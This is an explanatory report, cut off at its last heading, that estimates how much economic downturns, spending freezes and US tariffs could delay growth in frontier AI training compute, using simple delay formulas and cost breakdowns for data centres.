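# How economic downturns and shocks could slow growth in frontier AI training compute

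## What is frontier training compute, and how fast is it growing?

Frontier training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the most capable AI models of the day. It has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and AI companies and their backers have funded that growth by increasing their investment very quickly. Recessions, tariffs, credit squeezes and parts shortages can all reduce this investment or how much compute it buys. The question is whether they could slow the growth of training compute, and whether the delay would be months or years.

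### Basic terms

Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. A training run is the computation that turns an untrained model into a finished one. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post from November 2026, gives a simplified account in which the developer builds a large computer, pretrains a model on it by making the model predict a very large body of data, and then uses fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to bring out particular abilities. Everything after pretraining is called "post-training". Training compute is the total FLOP used in pretraining and post-training.

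Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in 2025. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates that training the model took 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $490 million. A hundred thousand of these chips would need a little over a hundred days to do that much computing.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Because capability is hard to rank, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if its training compute was among the ten largest when it was released, or the five largest in some of Epoch's later work. A compute stock is all the AI computing capacity that a company, or the world, has installed. Analysts often express it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Much of it comes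 from the hyperscalers, the companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. A recession is a broad fall in economic activity that lasts more than a few months; a common rule of thumb is two successive quarters of shrinking output. AI investment could slump without a recession or hold up during one.

### Fivefold a year, and where it comes from

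Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November. At that rate compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has risen roughly 10,000-fold in all. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate is 4× to 6× per year, which compounds to between 64× and 216× over three years.

Training compute is the product of how many chips a developer uses, how fast each one is, how long they run, and what fraction of their top speed they reach in practice. For models since 2018, Epoch AI fitted a separate growth trend to each of the first three:

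| Source of growth | Yearly multiple (median) | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69× | 1.50× to 1.91× | two-fifths |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | 1.36× to 1.48× | a quarter |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 1.37× to 1.71× | a third |

(The shares are calculated from logarithms because the growth multiples multiply rather than add.) Multiplied together, the three medians give about 3.6× a year, somewhat less than the 4.17× that the institute measured directly for the same period. They differ because some models have a known chip count but no known training duration, or the reverse, so each trend is based on a slightly different set of models. Among models with all three figures on record, the product grew 4.27× a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct measurement. The 5× figure is higher still because it covers a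 later period and only language models. Increases in the fraction of their top speed that chips achieved may have contributed another 1.1× a year, but only 22 models had usable estimates, and the institute left this factor out.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the leading AI supercomputers gained 1.6× a year in chips and 1.6× a year in performance per chip, or about 2.5× together. This separate estimate of hardware growth is close to the 2.4× obtained by multiplying the matching rows of the table. Bigger and better machines therefore account for only part of the growth in training compute, and developers got much of the rest by using those machines for longer on a single run.

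Growth in training compute can also be split into higher spending and better price-performance (the computing power that one dollar of hardware buys). Training costs have risen 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI, while price-performance has improved 1.49× a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these give compute growth of about 5.2× a year. By this rough calculation, bigger budgets have supplied about three-quarters of the growth and cheaper computing the other quarter. A downturn mostly affects budgets, and chips would probably keep improving for a while even if spending on them stopped growing.

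### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

A developer can increase training compute without adding chips by running the same chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier language-model training runs has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. But starting a run largely commits the developer to the chips and algorithms available at the time, and both improve quickly. Beyond a certain length, it is better to wait for better chips and algorithms and then train for a shorter time.

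A simplified calculation estimates the limit on the length of a training run. It assumes that the release date is fixed and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate *r*. A run of *L* years has to start *L* years before release, so its useful output is proportional to *L* × e^(−*rL*), which is greatest when *L* = 1/*r*. Epoch AI's central assumptions are that algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware price-performance 1.35× a year. These give *r* = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40 and *L* = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate (range 6.1 to 14.2 months). If algorithms improved 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, the same formula would give less than six months.

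On the current trend, training runs reach the limit on run length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The run-length multiple then drops to 1, and if everything else is unchanged, compute growth slows from 5× a year to about 3.6×. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster or by spreading one run across several sites. Adding chips faster takes money, so growth may depend more on investment after 2027 than it did before. The limit applies regardless of economic conditions, so anyone trying to explain a slowdown in training compute in 2028 will have to account for the limit before attributing the slowdown to the economy.

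### Runs, companies and the world

News reports quote several growth rates for "AI compute" as if they were interchangeable. They measure different things.

As of late 2026, the largest training run with a public compute estimate is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts it at nearly 10^27 FLOP, against 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 in 2023. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, traces these figures, which also appeared in the New York Times, to estimates by Epoch AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work (quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*). The previous record was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A larger run may already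 exist. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said in a May 2026 stock-market filing that Grok 5 was in training at its Colossus II data centre (quoted in Willison 2026), but it has not disclosed the size of that run.

A company's total spending on compute covers experiments and inference (running finished models for users) as well as training. According to a finding dated 18 November 2026 on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Anthropic's spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Computing power can grow faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it over time. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

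Worldwide, new AI computing capacity is growing more slowly. According to figures Epoch AI published in October 2026, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023. Epoch AI also sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Total installed capacity can grow at a different rate, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it about tripled in 2025.

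The fourth quantity is the share of a company's compute that goes into final training runs, the ones that produce a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it on final runs. The rest went to work such as smaller trial runs, synthetic data and models that were never released. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to publish their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are shares of R&D compute spending. OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so final runs were roughly 7% of its total compute spending. The share measured in FLOP is probably somewhat higher than the share in dollars, because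 experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. The OpenAI estimate also predates 2025, when the company's computing power quadrupled again.

A company whose compute grows 4× a year while the world's stock grows 3× takes a larger share of the total each year, so these rates can't both continue indefinitely. Companies still have room to expand their share, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used perhaps 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's tentative estimates. But if the two largest companies started from a combined 20% and these rates continued, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold around 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's chip supply. Continuing to grow 4× a year would require worldwide AI capex to more than double every year, even with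 chips improving.

### How reliable is the trend?

The evidence for 5× was better a few years ago. In 2024 Epoch AI tested its trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 4× to 5× a year implied 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. Since then the large companies have mostly stopped giving details. Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, and its Grok 4 estimate relies on often vague public statements by xAI.

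OpenAI had raised training compute by around 100× with each whole-numbered GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less than GPT-4.5, the model before it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. New post-training methods could match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining, and OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, applied them to a smaller model. Chips were also scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and also needed them for users and experiments.

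The best model is sometimes not the one trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, by Epoch AI's count, while the record for the largest training run kept rising. Training compute has also become harder to define. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, it is unclear whether the large model's compute should count toward the small model's total.

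GPT-6 Astra returned OpenAI to record-sized training runs, but it fell below the earlier growth trend. Extending the projection from GPT-3 to September 2026 gives about 2 × 10^27 FLOP at 4× a year and nearly 8 × 10^27 at 5×. Astra's total of just under 10^27 corresponds to about 3.6× a year. Astra also used only about twice as much compute as Grok 4 had fourteen months earlier, whereas growth of 5× a year would have produced a run more than six times as large as Grok 4's. This is weak evidence because it rests on a handful of estimates, GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, and an undisclosed run could be bigger. Still, it suggests that the largest runs may recently have grown closer to 3× or 4× a year than 5×, while spending on compute was rising steeply.

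## How much delay does a given loss of compute cause?

The delay can be calculated from the size of the compute loss and the rate at which compute would otherwise have grown. In a level shock, compute drops once and then grows at its old rate, and the delay is usually months. In a growth shock, the growth rate falls, so compute drops further behind its old path for as long as the slowdown lasts, and the delay can reach years.

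The delay caused by a given loss of compute depends on the baseline growth rate, which has been about 5× a year for the largest training runs and about 2.5× a year for the computing power of newly sold AI chips.

### A one-off loss

Suppose compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. A shock divides it by *k*, and then growth carries on as before. The developer reaches every later milestone *d* years late, where *d* is the time that growth needs to make up the lost factor. That means *g*^*d* = *k*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives:

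**delay in years = ln *k* / ln *g***

If compute halves, *k* is 2 and the delay is one doubling time. When compute grows 5× a year, this is 0.69 / 1.61 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. When it grows 2.5× a year, the delay is 9.1 months, because slower growth takes longer to make up the same loss.

Higher costs also cause a delay when the budget is fixed. If compute becomes 20% more expensive, the same money buys 1/1.2, or 83%, as much. So *k* is 1.2, and the delay is 1.4 months at 5× and 2.4 months at 2.5×. A 20% budget cut causes a slightly longer delay than a 20% cost increase because it divides compute by 1.25.

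The delay depends on the cost of the whole computing system. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out, chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers, networking and buildings. If chips made up half the total cost, a 20% rise in chip prices would raise the cost of compute by only 10%, causing a delay of about three weeks at 5× annual growth.

Several setbacks can occur at once, and their effects multiply. If costs rise by 20%, then by a further 30%, and the budget also halves, compute falls by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 × 2 = 3.12.

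| Headwind | Compute divided by | Delay at 5× a year | Delay at 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs up 20% | 1.2 | 1.4 months | 2.4 months |
| Costs up a further 30% | 1.3 | 2.0 months | 3.4 months |
| Budget halved | 2 | 5.2 months | 9.1 months |
| All of these | 3.12 | 8.5 months | 14.9 months |

The separate delays add up to the combined delay, apart from rounding, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. Even this severe combination causes a delay of less than nine months at 5× growth, if growth then returns to its old rate.

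A slump that cuts AI budgets would also weaken demand for chips, and chip makers might lower their prices, which would partly offset the cuts. One reader of Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, commented that most of Nvidia's profit margin might disappear by 2030, which would make data centres that use its chips 30% to 60% cheaper. If budgets halved while costs fell by 30%, compute would fall by a factor of only 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. At a normal growth rate of 5× a year, the delay would then be 2.5 months instead of 5.2.

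### A fall in the growth rate

Now suppose that growth slows from *g* to *g*′ for *T* years and then recovers. By the end of the slow period, compute has grown by a factor of *g*′^*T*. On the old path, that much growth would have taken only *T* × ln *g*′ / ln *g* years. The difference is the delay:

**delay in years = *T* × (1 − ln *g*′ / ln *g*)**

The most useful case is a spending freeze, in which AI companies keep buying compute but stop increasing their budgets. Growth then comes only from better hardware, which Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, put at 1.4× a year. A two-year freeze causes a delay of about 1.6 years if baseline growth is 5× a year, and about 1.3 years if it is 2.5×. The delay is shorter with the slower baseline because the freeze removes less growth, whereas a level shock causes a longer delay when the baseline is slower.

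Hardware may be improving a little faster than that. Epoch AI estimates the rate at 1.49× a year (90% interval 1.36× to 1.66×). At that rate, a two-year freeze causes a delay of 1.5 years against the 5× baseline and 1.1 years against the 2.5× baseline.

Performance per dollar improves unevenly, though, so the timing of a short spending freeze matters. Chips bought in 2024 gave on average 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, while chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. If training compute would otherwise grow 5× a year, a one-year freeze delays it by about ten months at the 2024 rate of improvement and about seven months at the 2025 rate.

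Estimating the delay from a deeper slump requires combining both formulas. Suppose budgets halve, stay there for two years, and then grow again at the old rate. Two years of hardware progress at 1.4× a year nearly cancel the halving, so compute ends those two years about where it started. The delay is therefore about two years, whatever the baseline growth rate.

Once growth is back at its old rate, the gap left by a growth shock behaves like a level shock. A two-year freeze leaves compute almost 13 times below a 5× path, and ln 13 / ln 5 again gives 1.6 years. This helps with forecasts that give only the size of a shortfall at a future date. For example, a LessWrong comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, suggests that the bursting of a bubble might leave models in 2031 with as little as a third of the compute in an optimistic projection. In that projection, compute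 grows 200- to 400-fold over five or six years, or between 2.4× and 3.3× a year, so a threefold shortfall would mean a delay of about 11 to 15 months.

### Why the delay can grow without limit

In the growth-shock formula, the delay is proportional to *T*, the length of the slowdown. If the old growth rate never returns, the delay grows without limit. The table shows how long compute takes to reach various multiples of its starting level if growth falls permanently from 5× to 1.4× a year.

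| Compute relative to the start | Time at 5× a year | Time at 1.4× a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 6.8 years | 5.4 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 13.7 years | 10.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 20.5 years | 16.2 years |

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems is growing 3.55× a year, and that growth will fall to 1.4× a year once companies can no longer increase their spending. On a log scale, that is about 3.7 times slower. At these rates, computing power would grow about 2,000-fold in the six years from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

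One-off losses of compute also cause longer delays when growth is slow. A halving takes two years to make up when compute grows 1.4× a year, compared with five months at 5× a year. One-off gains also save more time when growth is slow. In the comments on his essay, Nesov calculates that eliminating chip makers' profit margins would save at most 2.8 of those 22 years. The same price cut would bring compute forward by only about seven months if growth were still 5× a year.

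Growth in training compute can slow without a recession. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may sharply cut their investment in scaling if it fails to generate revenue, which would substantially slow the fivefold yearly growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another cause. Larger projects take longer to build, so investors wait longer to learn whether their last round of spending paid off. Epoch AI's best guess is that this would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster at OpenAI from around 2030 to around 2035. Measured from 2025, that doubles the wait, equivalent to average growth in OpenAI's compute stock falling from 2.2× a year to about 1.5×.

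A lasting slowdown in compute growth delays distant milestones the most, because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) find the same pattern in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which projects the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

### An argument about tariffs

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In April 2025, soon after the United States announced sweeping tariffs, a commenter discussing the scenario on LessWrong expected the tariffs to cause a recession that would slow progress for at least a year, and potentially for four or five. Nesov replied that setbacks would only slightly postpone the date when training systems became too expensive to keep scaling. The commenter later agreed that tariffs would delay things only slightly, but still thought they might cause a recession in which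 AI investment fell "quite a bit for a while".

The two were talking about different kinds of shock. A tariff makes compute more expensive, which is a level shock. For higher costs alone to cause a one-year delay, *k* would have to equal *g*, so the cost of compute would have to rise fivefold if baseline growth is 5× a year, or 2.5-fold if it is 2.5× a year. Any plausible tariff would raise costs by far less.

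A recession that holds down investment for years is a growth shock. The commenter's figure of one to five years was for the length of the slowdown, and the delay would be somewhat shorter. If spending stayed flat throughout, the delay would be 0.8 to 4 years at 5×, and 0.6 to 3.2 years at 2.5×. *Finance and AI Timelines*, another response to the AI 2027 scenario, suggests that in a recession or bear market, investors would become less willing to fund losses, and AI companies would have to move money and staff from ambitious research to products that sell.

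So the direct cost of a tariff may be the smaller part of the harm. A tariff that raises the cost of compute by 20% causes a delay of 1.4 months when training compute is growing 5× per year. A 7% chance that the tariff sets off a two-year spending freeze would add about as much expected delay.

Nesov's point needs one qualification. If companies reach a spending limit while the tariff is still in force, they can buy less compute within it. With growth down to 1.4× a year by then, a lasting 20% cost increase would cause a delay of more than six months.

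### How installed chips cushion a fall in purchases

A downturn reduces purchases of new chips, but the chips that companies already own keep working. The total stock of compute therefore changes less abruptly than purchases do.

Imagine a compute stock that grows 2.5× a year, from 100 units to 250, with no chips retired. The company bought 150 units during the year, so the last year's purchases make up 60% of the stock. To stay on trend it must buy 375 units the next year. If it buys less, this happens:

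| Purchases in the next year | Units bought | Stock at the end | Growth of the stock | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | 375 | 625 | 2.5× | none |
| Flat | 150 | 400 | 1.6× | 5.8 months |
| Halved | 75 | 325 | 1.3× | 8.6 months |
| None | 0 | 250 | 1.0× | 12 months |

These purchases are measured in units of computing power. Flat spending in dollars would cause a shorter delay, because each dollar buys more computing power as chips improve. If price-performance rose 1.4× a year, the same budget would buy 210 units, the stock would grow 1.84×, and the delay would be four months.

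The world's stock of AI compute has grown much like the one in the example. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that compute capacity grew 2.6× in the year to November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025, when the stock roughly tripled, companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute as in 2024. When a stock triples in a year, two-thirds of it is less than a year old, so repeating the same purchases the next year would still multiply it by 1.67.

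Flat spending can keep adding to the stock for years, as Epoch AI notes, but the percentage growth falls each year unless price-performance improves enough to make up for it. If purchases in the example stay at 150 units for a second year, the stock grows only 1.38×, and the delay reaches almost 14 months by the end of that year.

Ignoring retirements is reasonable while growth is fast. Epoch AI also ignores them in its chip sales data, reasoning that they probably have little effect on the total. In the example, chips bought in the last two years make up 84% of the stock, so scrapping older ones would hardly matter. Retirements would matter more in a long slump, because old chips would become a larger share of the total. If purchases stayed flat for longer than a chip's working life, new chips would only replace worn-out ones.

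A decision to spend less also takes time to affect compute. Chips already on order still arrive, and builders usually finish data centres that are nearly complete. The writer Benjamin Todd argues that if an AI bubble burst, a cut in capital expenditure might take a couple of years to show, because past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth. By then, he adds, further advances might have attracted new investment. The table shows cuts in deliveries, which could come well after the cuts in budgets.

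### What the formulas assume

Both formulas assume a steady baseline, a proportional response and no rebound.

A steady baseline means that compute would have kept growing at the same rate without the shock, but growth might have slowed anyway. The limit on run length alone could slow it to about 3.6× a year. Using that slower baseline changes the estimated delays only slightly. The delay from a halving of compute becomes 6.5 months instead of 5.2, and the delay from a two-year spending freeze becomes about 1.5 years instead of 1.6.

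If companies respond proportionally, training compute falls by the same factor as the money or chips available, but in practice they choose what to cut. According to Epoch AI, AI companies whose total compute is growing by less than 5× a year could still increase training compute 5× a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share. They could also be forced to give it a smaller share. About a quarter of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 went on running models for users. If the company had lost a fifth of its compute budget but kept serving every user, its research compute would have fallen by 27%. At 5× growth a year, that is a delay of 2.4 months, compared with 1.7 months if it had cut everything equally.

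The assumption of no rebound is probably the most pessimistic. After a slump, investors may return with money they had held back, and growth may run above its old rate. But catching up completely is hard. If baseline growth is 2.5× a year, a two-year spending freeze leaves compute 3.2 times lower than it would have been, and closing that gap in the next two years would take growth of about 4.5× a year. With baseline growth of 5× a year, it would take about 18× a year. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so if their owners cancel expansions during the slump, even a return to the old growth rate could be slow.

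## How much have tariffs and supply shocks raised the cost of compute?

US tariffs have probably raised the cost of building a large AI data centre by only a few per cent, because the government has exempted most of the computers inside it. A tariff that covered chips and servers could raise the cost by 15% to 20%, delaying compute by one to two and a half months. Shortages of memory and electrical equipment have also raised prices, but much of the increase comes from AI companies' own orders. Losing Taiwan's chip supply would be far more serious, because buyers could not make up for it by paying more.

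### What an AI data centre costs

*The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a cost breakdown from the consultancy McKinsey. Servers make up about 52% of a data centre's capital cost, storage 12%, networking 1.5%, and the building, power supply and cooling the remaining 34.5% or so. Chips account for more than 80% of the value of a server and about 54% of spending on the whole facility. Memory is not listed separately because it is split between servers and storage.

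The Council on Foreign Relations commentary *The AI Bubble Is Getting Closer to Popping* gives a lower share for the servers, chips and other electronics that the government has exempted from tariffs, at roughly a third of the total. The CSIS brief's higher share is more plausible for AI data centres, which contain many expensive chips. It also fits a calculation in CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would amount to a 15.6% tax on data-centre construction, which implies that the tariff would apply to about 62% of the cost. The CSIS and CCIA figures aren't fully independent, since CCIA, a technology-industry lobby group, paid for the CSIS brief.

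The table estimates the effect of tariffs in two cases by multiplying each part's share of the total cost by the fraction of it that is imported and by the tariff rate, then adding up the results. In the first case, computers are exempt and tariffs apply only to imported goods for the building, power and cooling. In the second, all the computer hardware is imported and subject to a 25% tariff. Both cases assume that imported goods make up a third of the cost of building, power and cooling, that the average tariff on those goods is 25%, and that buyers bear the full cost of the tariffs.

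| Part | Share of total cost | Rise in total cost, computers exempt | Rise in total cost, computers taxed at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | 52% | 0 | 13.0% |
| Storage | 12% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Networking | 1.5% | 0 | 0.4% |
| Building, power and cooling | 34.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Total | 100% | 2.9% | 19.3% |

If computers are exempt from tariffs, the delay is about a week when compute is growing 5× a year and less than two weeks at 2.5×. If they are taxed, the delay is 1.3 months at 5× and 2.3 months at 2.5×.

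The one-third and the 25% in the bottom row are guesses, but only large errors in them would change the conclusion. If everything in that row were imported and tariffed at 25%, the total cost would still rise by only 8.6%. An earlier CSIS commentary, *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout*, estimated that current and proposed tariffs would add $75 billion to $100 billion over five years, or 2.5% to 3.3% of the $3 trillion in its title. These figures apply only to data centres in the United States, since a company building elsewhere does not pay American tariffs.

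### The forecasts of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Donald Trump announced tariffs on almost every US trading partner. Axios then argued in *Why tariffs are kryptonite to the AI business* that the tariffs made an AI slowdown, or even a crash, much more likely, because investors would wait before committing billions more and a recession would dry up research funding. It expected the largest companies to have enough cash to get through. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that costs could rise by up to 30% and that companies would freeze projects until they understood the effect. The chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis thought tighter financial conditions could slow building in the short term.

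According to Marketplace's *Doubts rise about AI data center investment amid economic uncertainty*, Microsoft paused some construction, including a $1 billion project in Ohio, and Amazon reportedly slowed some of its data-centre leasing. Neither company publicly blamed tariffs or higher costs. Jeff Brown, who runs a property investment firm and invested in four Midwestern data centres in 2023, told Marketplace he thought tariffs and other rising construction costs would make the same buildings at least 20% more expensive.

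The expected slowdown in AI investment did not happen. At the start of 2025, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft planned to spend $320 billion that year. By December, the investment firm KKR put AI-related capex at the four largest hyperscalers at more than $350 billion, according to The National's *Bubble or not, AI spending is keeping the US economy humming*. All four had raised their spending forecasts, as had Oracle. An economist at Oxford Economics told the newspaper that US imports of computers and semiconductors were 40% to 50% higher than a year earlier. Imports stayed high in 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, counts $143.2 billion of computer processing units entering the country in the first half of the year. CSIS puts server imports from Mexico and Taiwan, the two main suppliers, at $166 billion for all of 2025, though the two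 categories may not match exactly.

Import values are a poor guide to how much computing power arrived, however. CCIA found that the number of processing units imported from Mexico fell 24% in the year to August 2026 while their total value more than doubled, so the average unit cost at least 2.6 times as much. CCIA describes this as servers becoming more expensive, but an AI server can hold far more computing power than an ordinary one, so the price of a server is a poor measure of the price of computation. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute stock roughly tripled in 2025, which is better evidence that the build-out continued.

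The forecasters' biggest mistake was about what the tariffs would cover. The 30% warning assumed duties on nearly every data centre component, and the Fortune analyst was unsure whether the exemption for chips would still apply once a manufacturer had built them into a server. The administration then exempted servers, semiconductors and circuit boards, as CFR notes, but still taxed imported building materials. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the effect of a tariff on servers. It is stronger evidence against the prediction that investors would pull back, because companies spent more than they had planned despite that spring's fear and uncertainty. But nobody knows how much they would have spent without the tariffs.

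### Tariff law in December 2026

Three kinds of US duty, each based on a different law, can affect data centres. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows duties in response to unfair foreign practices. The president imposed the April 2025 tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), and the Supreme Court struck them down in February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

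| Duty | Rate | Status | Treatment of data-centre computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 232, semiconductors | 25% on certain advanced chips and products containing them | In force since January 2026 | Exempt in large US data centres |
| Section 232, metals | 50%, 25% or 15% of the product's full value | Current rates in force since April 2026 | GPU boards excluded |
| Section 301, forced labour | 10% or 12.5% | In force since July 2026, under challenge in court | Earlier exemptions largely kept |
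| Section 301, excess capacity | Mostly 15% to 35% | Proposed in November 2026 | Exempt, except for up to 10% on technology from China |

The chip tariff is narrow. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of covered chips. According to Mondaq's legal summary, *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, the tariff applies to two narrow bands of processing performance and memory bandwidth, so a chip can fall outside it by being either too fast or too slow. Even chips within the bands are exempt if they are for a US data centre that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI. Other exemptions cover research and development, repairs, and start-ups with revenue below $1 billion. A frontier developer building a very large site therefore pays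 little or nothing.

That could change, because the January proclamation allows for a second phase with "significant" tariffs on a wider range of products. The Commerce Department's review of the data-centre exemption was due on 1 July but was still unpublished in late August (Stan, 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*). In October, CCIA described the exemption as still under review. By the end of November, the US government had not announced a wider chip tariff, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (*半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*). Taiwan's cabinet says it has secured a zero rate for chips within a quota and a rate of at most 15% beyond it.

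The exemptions in a second phase would matter as much as its rate. CSIS estimates that about 80% of the chips the United States imports arrive inside other products, so a tariff that exempted loose chips but covered servers would reduce the burden by only about a fifth. But exempting companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States would spare most of the industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has described such a plan, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

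CCIA predicted in the original version of *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) that, if companies lost the exemption, they would relocate, cancel or delay about 20% of the data centres planned in the United States for 2026 to 2030. If all of that computing power disappeared, the delay would be 1.7 months at 5× growth. But a data centre that moves to another country still adds to the world's compute, and CCIA has an interest in a high estimate.

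The most extreme tariff discussed has been 100% on all semiconductors and products containing them. CSIS calculates that it would add $1.44 trillion to a $2.7 trillion build-out, a 53% increase. This assumes every chip is imported, but CSIS puts the imported share at 60%, which would lower the increase to about 32%. If compute is growing 5× a year, a 53% cost increase would delay it by 3.2 months and a 32% increase by 2.1 months. At 2.5× a year, the delays would be 5.6 and 3.7 months.

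Metal duties, by contrast, already apply to parts of the build-out. Since 6 April 2026, importers have paid them on a product's full customs value, whatever its metal content, under a proclamation in the Federal Register, *Strengthening Actions Taken To Adjust Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* (2026). Goods made almost entirely of steel, aluminium or copper generally face a 50% duty, and many products made largely of them face 25%. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strengthens Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports* (2026) lists a lower rate of 15% until the end of 2027 for certain industrial machinery and electrical grid equipment. At that rate, the importer of a $1 million transformer in that group pays $150,000 in duty. The group's rate generally rises to 25% in January 2028. A second proclamation in June, the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes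 for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*, extended the lower rate to some other machinery, such as farm equipment, but kept the basic structure.

In 2025, CFR described 50% tariffs on steel, aluminium and copper wire as falling hardest on metal-heavy grid equipment such as transformers and power lines. CSIS finds that, inside the data centre, these metal duties apply mainly to structural steel and cooling units. On its reading of the product lists, they do not cover large backup generators, switchgear or the systems that keep power flowing during an outage. Such equipment may still be subject to the general Section 301 duties, which exempt only certain listed products and goods already subject to the metal duties.

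The legal basis for those general duties has changed twice, with little effect on computers. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the government imposed temporary tariffs under Section 122. When they expired in July, it replaced them with duties of 10% or 12.5% on 60 economies that it accused of failing to ban goods made with forced labour. Mondaq's *From IEEPA To Section 301* (2026) reports that the new duties largely kept the earlier exemptions, so servers and chips probably still enter duty-free. Importers have challenged the July duties at the Court of International Trade, which heard the case on 30 September and had not ruled by late November, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026).

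On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed further tariffs on 14 economies, including China, Taiwan and the European Union, over excess manufacturing capacity. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* describes them as legally stronger than the emergency tariffs, because they require an investigation and a public hearing first. Servers, storage and chips are on the exemption lists for every economy except China, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. Lithium-ion batteries, which data centres use for backup power, are not exempt. The government must announce its final decision by 11 March 2027.

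### Memory, electricity and equipment

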